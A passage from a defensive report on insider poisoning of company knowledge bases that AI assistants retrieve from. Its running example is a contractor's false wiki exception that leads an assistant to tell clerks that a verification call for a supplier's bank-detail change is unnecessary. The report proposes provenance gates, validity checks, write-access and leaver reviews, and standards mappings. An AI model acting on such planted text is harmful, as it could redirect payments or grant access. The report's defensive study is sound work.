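| It finds the number on a wiki page that the company treats as untrusted | Outside material | Held, as with the email |

In the first row, the false exception cannot release the payment by itself, because the gate checks the source of the account number and ignores anything written on a page about phone calls. The company's supplier register still has the old number, so the gate cannot confirm the new one there and prompts the clerk to authorise the change. But the gate does not restrict the assistant's ordinary answers, so the clerk can ask whether a call is necessary, be told that the case is exempt, and approve the change.

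To prevent this, the company would have to enforce the real rule in software. The software would refuse every change of bank details, however the new details arrived, until a second employee had recorded a call to the phone number already on file. Nobody could then waive the call by editing a wiki page. The second employee would have to make the call personally, because a clerk who believed the exception might mark the call as done without making it.

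Giving a whole wiki one trust label causes problems when an agent can change permissions. Suppose an insider adds a line to a runbook giving a support account administrator rights. If the company labels the whole wiki as trusted, the agent can act on that line. If it labels the whole wiki as untrusted, the agent needs confirmation for every critical value it takes from a runbook, and employees may start approving requests without reading them. A workable compromise is to let approved versions support an action and treat all other wiki text as outside material. For permission changes, the gate could also require a request from the system's owner.

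### Checking that an approval still holds

Suppose the finance manager really had approved the exception in March, for a four-week software change, and withdrawn it in April. Its provenance would be perfect, with a genuine author and approver and a valid signature, but it would be the wrong rule to apply in September.

Shen and colleagues call the missing check retrieval-time validity, meaning whether a record is still current when the assistant reads it. They point out that an organisation's own withdrawn policy would pass both Sharma's signature check and Louck's origin check. In one of their scenarios, a withdrawn rule had let a single operator transfer up to $1,000,000. Their experiments showed that filtering out withdrawn records works far better than asking the model to disregard them.

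The software needs to check separately whether an approval is still valid, because a signature made in March cannot show that the approval was withdrawn in April. It has to either look up the approval when someone asks a question or update the index as soon as the approval changes. By contrast, the company should save the writer's employment status with each edit at the time of writing, because a personnel system consulted in September may show only that the contractor has left.

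A validity check cannot replace provenance either. The contractor's unapproved exception has no expiry date and nobody has withdrawn it, so a filter that removes only withdrawn records would let it through. The assistant's software has to confirm that someone with authority approved this version and that the approval is still in force.

### What official guidance asks for

The most relevant official document is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA announced it on 22 May 2025 in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* and encouraged defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

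The guidance recommends that organisations trace where data came from and log its path through an AI system. It recommends keeping this record in a signed, append-only ledger, so that nobody can alter data unnoticed. The original data should carry a digital signature, and anyone who revises it should sign the revision. The guidance also recommends that organisations protect data against insiders from the moment they take it in.

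On the payments page, these measures would not have stopped the contractor's edit, but they would preserve it under the contractor's own signature, even if someone later deleted the account. The guidance includes a caution that signed metadata on media files cannot by itself show whether the content is true.

Its advice on signatures is also written for datasets used to train or adjust models. A company would have to adapt it to a wiki that employees edit all day, probably by having the software sign each edit automatically with the employee's key. For systems that retrieve documents, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend provenance labels and freshness checks. To guard against insiders, they also recommend approval workflows and separation of duties, which would stop the contractor from approving the exception alone.

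An append-only ledger keeps the planted text as well. The assistant should therefore search only an index built from versions that are approved and still in force, never the ledger itself.

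## Reviewing write access and the content of people who leave

Most companies already review access periodically and close the accounts of people who leave. In the case of the payments page, both routines could have worked perfectly without anyone reading what the contractor had written. The contractor needed the editing permission for the project and lost it on time.

Access reviewers mostly look at who can open confidential data, such as payroll files. The payments page isn't confidential, so few would spend time on it. Designs for governing company AI often focus on read access too. Sure's AGL-1 model begins with whether a user, agent or workflow may retrieve a piece of knowledge. It also includes monitoring for "orphaned" knowledge, but a page stops looking orphaned as soon as a manager takes it over, even if the manager never reads it.

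### What the standards require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a large catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, reproduces the current text. FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)* contains 17 controls and enhancements. When someone's employment ends, control PS-4 requires the organisation to:

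- disable the person's access within a period that it sets;
- revoke their credentials;
- hold an exit interview that covers security;
- collect security-related property;
- keep its own access to the information and systems the person controlled.

The last requirement preserves the leaver's documents, but none of the 17 controls requires anyone to check whether those documents are correct. PS-7, which covers contractors, requires outside providers to tell the organisation when someone with credentials or system privileges leaves or moves, but it doesn't cover what that person wrote either.

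FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* requires periodic account reviews and new passwords for shared accounts when somebody leaves the group (AC-2). It also requires a periodic check that people still need their privileges (AC-6(7)). AC-22 requires people to review content, but only on public systems and only to find information that should have stayed private.

A company could still build the missing reviews from this catalogue, because many controls have blanks for it to fill in. Under AC-6(7), it could choose to review everyone who can edit the payments page. AC-3(2) requires two people to authorise the actions the company selects. AC-4(9) requires human review of the information flows it selects, which could include the flow from a wiki to an index. But FedRAMP includes neither AC-3(2) nor AC-4(9) in its baselines, the sets of controls that cloud providers have to meet.

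NIST may yet fill the gap. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes a project to adapt the catalogue to AI assistants and agents, among other systems. The project was renamed in October 2026, after an executive order directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The only outline NIST lists so far is for predictive AI.

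ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, has one control for granting, reviewing and removing access rights (5.18) and another for the security duties people keep after they leave (6.5). A company could apply 5.18 to write access, but neither control specifically requires it to check a leaver's documents.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software risks, comes closer in *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, which names insiders as a source of poisoned data and recommends regular audits of the knowledge base. The entry also recommends accepting data only from "trusted and verified sources", but the contractor was a trusted and verified source in March. OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its language-model list in August. According to Invicti, a security company, the vector and embedding entry moved from eighth to ninth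 place with its scope unchanged. Cyber Security News reports that the new edition advises developers to "Authorize Before Retrieval", which again concerns read access.

OWASP has a separate list for agents, with an entry on poisoned memory and context. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), the entry's co-lead says the central problem is an agent carrying untrusted input forward. *OWASP ASI06*, a summary by the vendor PointGuard AI, lists defences that include checking everything an agent writes to memory and the "decay of unverified entries", which means an entry loses influence unless somebody confirms it. Decay could weaken a leaver's false statement even if nobody suspects them, but it would also weaken true rules that people rarely need.

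MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, includes poisoning of retrieval data. Security teams can use it to describe the threat, but it is not a procedure for handling departures.

### Reviewing who can write

A *write-access review* is a periodic check of who can add or change content that an AI system reads. The procedure below follows from the experiments and cases already described, but no study appears to have tested it.

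The review starts with a list of every source that the company's assistants search or load. The team that runs an assistant can export a list of its connections, which may include old project drives, ticket archives, chat channels and agent memory as well as the official wiki. Each source needs a named owner outside the IT department who knows what it should contain.

The reviewers then identify who can write to each source, which is often many more people than the page settings show. Permissions can come through groups, groups inside other groups, and links that let anyone edit. Service accounts, the logins that software uses, may copy text into a wiki from another system, so everyone who can edit that system can also write to the wiki. A ticket archive may contain customer emails, so outsiders write to it every day. The reviewers should also include anyone who can add members to an editing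 group or connect a new source to the index.

For the payments page, the result might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Route to write access | People | People who need it |
|---|---|---|
| Named editors | 3 | 3 |
| Finance department group | 41 | 4 |
| Finance-system project group, including contractors | 18 | 0 once the project ends |
| Account that copies pages from the old intranet | 25 who can edit the intranet | 0 |

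87 people can change the rule on telephone calls, if nobody is counted twice, but only seven need to. A reviewer who checked only the editors listed by name would have found nothing wrong.

After that, page owners rank the pages by the harm a wrong answer could do. A page belongs in the highest rank if one wrong answer could move money, grant access, switch off a safeguard or injure someone. It should also rank higher if an agent can act on it without a person reading the answer, or if no other page covers the subject. The number of readers is a poor guide to harm, because clerks may need the rule on bank details only a few times a year.

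| Rank | Examples | Who can write | Before an edit reaches the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Bank-detail changes, access rights, backup runbooks | A few named people | A second person approves that version |
| Middle | Refund limits, contract terms | The responsible team | The owner gets a notice and checks the edit within a week |
| Lowest | Meeting notes, office guides | Any employee | No check |

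The second approver has to know the real rule, see exactly which words changed, and be free to refuse. A junior clerk is a weak check on a manager's edit. Approval gives no protection if both people are in on the sabotage. Cappelli and colleagues, in a 2013 update to their study of insiders who used programming, describe three employees who ran an insurance-data company's computer systems and sabotaged them together for more than eight months.

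Requiring a second approval is practical only if few pages are in the highest rank. Suppose a company with 200,000 pages puts 1% of them in that rank, and each of those pages changes twice a year. At five minutes per approval, the 4,000 approvals take about 333 hours a year. If managers put 10% of pages in that rank, approvals take more than 3,300 hours a year, and approvers will probably start approving edits without reading them.

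The company should repeat the review on a schedule and whenever it connects a new source or gives an agent a new tool. A runbook that only engineers used to read becomes more dangerous once an agent can carry out its steps.

### Reviewing what a leaver wrote

Restricting write access would not have stopped the contractor if editing the payments page was part of the job. A review when someone leaves covers the content they leave behind.

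The review should start when the employee gives notice, or about a month before a contract ends, while the author can still answer questions. The reviewer first exports everything the person's account created or changed. Edits to other people's pages matter as much as new pages, since the false exception was one sentence added to an existing page. The export should also cover tickets, runbooks, templates, shared files and any agent memory that the person could write to.

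Corrections people make to the assistant's answers also belong on the list. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes a support worker who replaces an assistant's unsuitable answer with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The company logs the correction, turns it into an example for the assistant to retrieve, and may later use it to train the assistant's successor. Each step makes it harder to tell who contributed what or to remove one person's contribution, so it is easier to check a correction before the company reuses it.

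Reviewers then check the highest-ranked pages first, followed by edits that changed a phone number, account number, limit, exception or command. They can use the assistant's logs, which show how often it retrieves each page, to help order the rest. They should still keep a rarely retrieved page at the front of the queue if a false answer from it could do serious harm.

The person taking over each important page then has to verify it against a source independent of the leaver, such as a signed policy, the live system's settings or the manager who made the rule. For the payments exception, asking the head of finance would be enough. Accepting ownership of 300 pages with one click does not count as verification. The new owner should record what they checked and when.

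The assistant should not use the leaver's edits to the highest-ranked pages until someone has verified them. It can answer from the last approved version or, if there isn't one, refer the question to a named person. Lower-ranked pages can stay in use. When the company dismisses someone or discovers a hijacked account, it may not have time to review anything first, so it should also suspend recent edits to middle-ranked pages.

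A review completed a week before departure misses anything the person writes in the final week. The company can withdraw write access to the highest-ranked pages when the person gives notice, or repeat the review after the account closes.

### How far back to look

The nearest evidence on timing comes from CERT. Flynn, Clark and colleagues, in *Four Insider IT Sabotage Mitigation Patterns and an Initial Effectiveness Analysis*, examined 46 cases of sabotage by current and former insiders. A "mitigation pattern" pairs a recurring problem with a proposed remedy. The four remedies were:

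- restricting and monitoring remote work outside a person's normal hours;
- monitoring more closely around a resignation or dismissal;
- blocking remote logins to a colleague's account from a machine not linked to that account;
- closing every route of access after someone leaves.

The last remedy comes with a checklist for departures that includes ending live connections, the step Opexus missed with Muneeb Akhter. The checklist also covers hardware, badges, shared passwords and telling colleagues about the departure, but it does not cover documents. The researchers had good reason to concentrate on access, because 17 of the 27 cases with relevant information (63%) involved access after termination.

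In discussing closer monitoring as a remedy, Flynn and colleagues report that 57% of cases with the necessary dates began within 60 days before or after the insider left or gave notice. A chart in the same paper suggests a higher share, with at least 19 of 28 attacks within 50 days of departure. Either figure would be misleading as a guide to planted content, because it includes attacks that began after the person had left. Fifteen of the 28 began after termination, too late for a content review at departure to find them.

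The other 13 attacks are more relevant:

| Start of attack | Cases |
|---|---|
| On the day of termination | 8 |
| 1–15 days before | 2 |
| 16–30 days before | 1 |
| 51–100 days before | 1 |
| More than 200 days before | 1 |

A 30-day look-back would have covered 11 of these 13 attacks, and a 100-day one would have covered 12. Eight took place on the final day, which is the best reason to run the list again after the account closes.

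Thirteen cases are too few to settle the question, and none of them involved planted text. An angry employee who deletes files has little reason to do it months early, but someone who wants a false sentence to look established has a strong reason to plant it early, and may also hope that reviewers will check only recent edits. Cappelli and colleagues' 2013 update is consistent with this. In 34 of its 49 cases the insider was still employed at the time of the attack, and the insiders most often used their own accounts and access that the organisation had given them.

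Flynn and colleagues call their results inconclusive. Several people had coded the cases, but their agreement had not passed the usual statistical test. The researchers also had no comparison group of ordinary employees. They note that about 30% of the saboteurs in CERT's database had been arrested before, but about 30% of all Americans have been arrested by the age of 23, so the figure alone does not show that an arrest record is a warning sign.

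A reasonable compromise is to review the person's last 90 days of edits on most pages and their edits over their whole employment on the highest-ranked ones. If few people can edit those pages, one person's complete history on them may be only a dozen edits. For a compromised insider, the review should start from the earliest date the intruder could have had the account.

No study appears to have measured whether reviewing write access or what leavers wrote reduces harm from planted content, or how many false statements a new owner would recognise. Flynn and colleagues knew of no organisation that had tried their four patterns. A company that tests its assistant with harmless false statements, as suggested earlier, could give the same test pages to its reviewers and count how many of the statements they find.

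### Contractors

Contractors were the insiders in 11 of Cappelli and colleagues' 49 cases. Nobody knows what share of the workforce they made up, so the count is not evidence that they are more dangerous than employees. A contractor's departure is easier to miss than an employee's, because the personnel department may have no record of the person, and the agency that employs them may move them to another client without telling anyone who manages the wiki.

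Every contractor account should expire on a set date unless somebody renews it. AC-2 has enhancements for disabling expired and temporary accounts automatically. The leaver review can also start automatically a month before the expiry date, so it doesn't depend on a manager remembering it. The contract should require the agency to report early departures within a day or two, as PS-7 allows.

Each contractor also needs a named sponsor, an employee who is responsible for the contractor's access and content. On the payments project, the sponsor would have received a list of the contractor's edits in February and had to account for each one. If the sponsor leaves before the contractor does, the company has to appoint another at once.

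Giving contractors a separate space reduces the work further. They can write in a project area that the company's general assistant does not search, and the sponsor can read finished pages before moving them into the main wiki. With this setup, the contractor would have had to propose the exception to an employee instead of adding it directly. However, colleagues may copy useful text out of the project area without checking it, especially if the sponsor takes weeks to respond.

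A change of employment status can matter as much as a departure. Cappelli and colleagues describe a software developer who moved to another state and, for legal reasons, had to become a contractor. The developer resented the reduced benefits and was later given a month's notice. That same day, the developer logged in remotely during working hours, deleted several pieces of unfinished software, altered the system logs and resigned. Recovering the data cost the company more than $20,000. A review when the developer became a contractor might have reduced the developer's access, and withdrawing access when the company gave notice would probably have prevented the deletions.

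### The cost of 150 leavers

Suppose 150 people leave the company each year and each has written or edited 300 pages, with no overlap. That makes 45,000 pages. One of the leavers has planted false statements on four of them. A detector that catches 90% of planted pages and wrongly flags 1% of the others finds 3.6 of the four on average and raises about 450 false alarms:

$$0.9\times 4=3.6\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.01\times(45{,}000-4)\approx 450$$

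About 0.8% of the alarms are real, compared with 0.2% when the same detector scanned all 200,000 pages. The improvement comes entirely from assuming that all four planted pages are among the leavers' pages. If a current employee wrote them, the leaver review will find none of them.

The table compares four ways of doing the work, at ten minutes per page.

| Method | Pages that people read | Hours | Planted pages found |
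|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on all 200,000 pages | About 2,004 | 334 | 3.6 |
| Detector on the leavers' 45,000 pages | About 454 | 76 | 3.6 |
| Reading every leaver page | 45,000 | 7,500 | Up to 4 |
| Reading the 15 riskiest pages per leaver | 2,250 | 375 | Up to 4, if triage selects them |

The detector looks like the best choice at 76 hours, but the assumed 90% catch rate is optimistic for fluent false statements that no other page contradicts. If the detector caught only 10% of them, it would find on average 0.4 of the four and still raise 450 false alarms.

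Reading the 15 riskiest pages takes five times as long, or two and a half hours per leaver, but it can catch a planted statement that looks ordinary. The new owners should be reading those pages anyway. Reading everything would take 50 hours per leaver, which few companies would accept. So the review is feasible only with triage, which also limits what it can find. If triage selects two of the four planted pages and the new owners recognise 80% of false statements, the review finds 1.6 of the four on average.

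At an assumed $60 an hour, 375 hours of review would cost $22,500 a year. The average loss across all the sabotage cases Flynn and colleagues studied was $278,000, so the review would pay for itself if it prevented one such loss every 12 years. But the average was only $18,500 among the cases that matched their pattern on resignations and dismissals, so the review would lose money even if it prevented one of those a year. These figures are old and cover other kinds of sabotage. A company would do better to estimate its own worst case, such as the largest supplier payment that one clerk can redirect. The calculation also leaves out the value of correcting honest mistakes.

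### Delay, lost knowledge and suspicion

Approvals and suspensions can delay urgent corrections. If a departing engineer corrects a dangerous instruction in a backup runbook and the fix waits two weeks for approval, the assistant will keep giving the old instruction during that time. The highest rank therefore needs an approval deadline of perhaps one working day and an on-call approver for emergencies. If nobody can decide in time, the assistant should send the question to a person instead of using either version.

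A stricter review could also hide the knowledge that the company most needs, such as leavers' handover notes on subjects that nobody else understands. Suspending everything that leavers wrote would do certain harm to prevent an unlikely attack. This is a strong argument against blanket suspension, but a much weaker one against suspending only their edits to the highest-ranked pages. It is also a reason to start the review early, while the engineer is still employed and can show the new owner how the system works.

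Nearly all leavers are honest (149 of the 150 in the example), and a review may make them feel accused. Flynn and colleagues list the risk that loyal employees will feel "untrusted and disrespected" as a drawback of extra monitoring. The company can reduce that risk by reviewing every leaver the same way, including executives, and presenting the review as part of the handover. Errors found in the review should stay out of job references unless there is separate evidence of intent. Reviewing only people who left on bad terms would be less work, but it could miss the supplier-payments contractor, who wanted money and may have left on good terms.

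Employment and privacy law may limit the review. Flynn and colleagues advise taking legal advice before any targeted monitoring, because the rules vary by country, state and even city. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an employee whose employer had read his private messages, partly because the Romanian courts had not established whether the company had warned him in advance. In Germany, works councils have a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour.

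Reading the company's payments page is much less intrusive than reading private messages, but an inventory of everything one person wrote is still personal data in Europe. Personal drives and chats need more caution than wikis. The company should tell employees about the review when they join, limit it to content that its AI systems read, and delete the inventory once the content's new owners have finished reviewing it.

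### Who keeps the expertise

Employees may also have a claim to some of what the review covers. Ekelhart and colleagues use the term "expertise capture" for when company-controlled AI absorbs workers' judgement. They cite a study of more than 5,000 customer-support workers whose AI assistant had learned from successful colleagues' conversations. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and the least experienced workers gained most. When the successful workers leave, they lose access to what they taught the assistant, but the company keeps using it.

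They also cite research showing that workers hold back knowledge when they expect the company to use it against them. Reviewing the content of people who leave could make this worse if it looks like a last attempt to extract everything they know. The company would then have fewer useful pages as well as fewer planted statements.

Ekelhart and colleagues propose recording authorship as people write, separating transferable skills from company information, and giving the worker and the company an exit procedure that software can carry out. The authorship records would be just as useful for reviewing what a departing worker wrote, and a contractor could use them to identify general-purpose prompts or templates to take to the next job. The researchers do not settle who owns what, and accept that the company has claims because it pays for the work and has to protect its clients' information.

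The two aims conflict if workers can withdraw their contributions when they leave. A saboteur could use that right to erase the evidence after a false statement has spread to other documents. Departing workers could instead take copies of general material, with client details removed, while the company keeps the originals and their edit history. Policies such as the rule on supplier calls would stay with the company, because they record its decisions rather than one person's skill.
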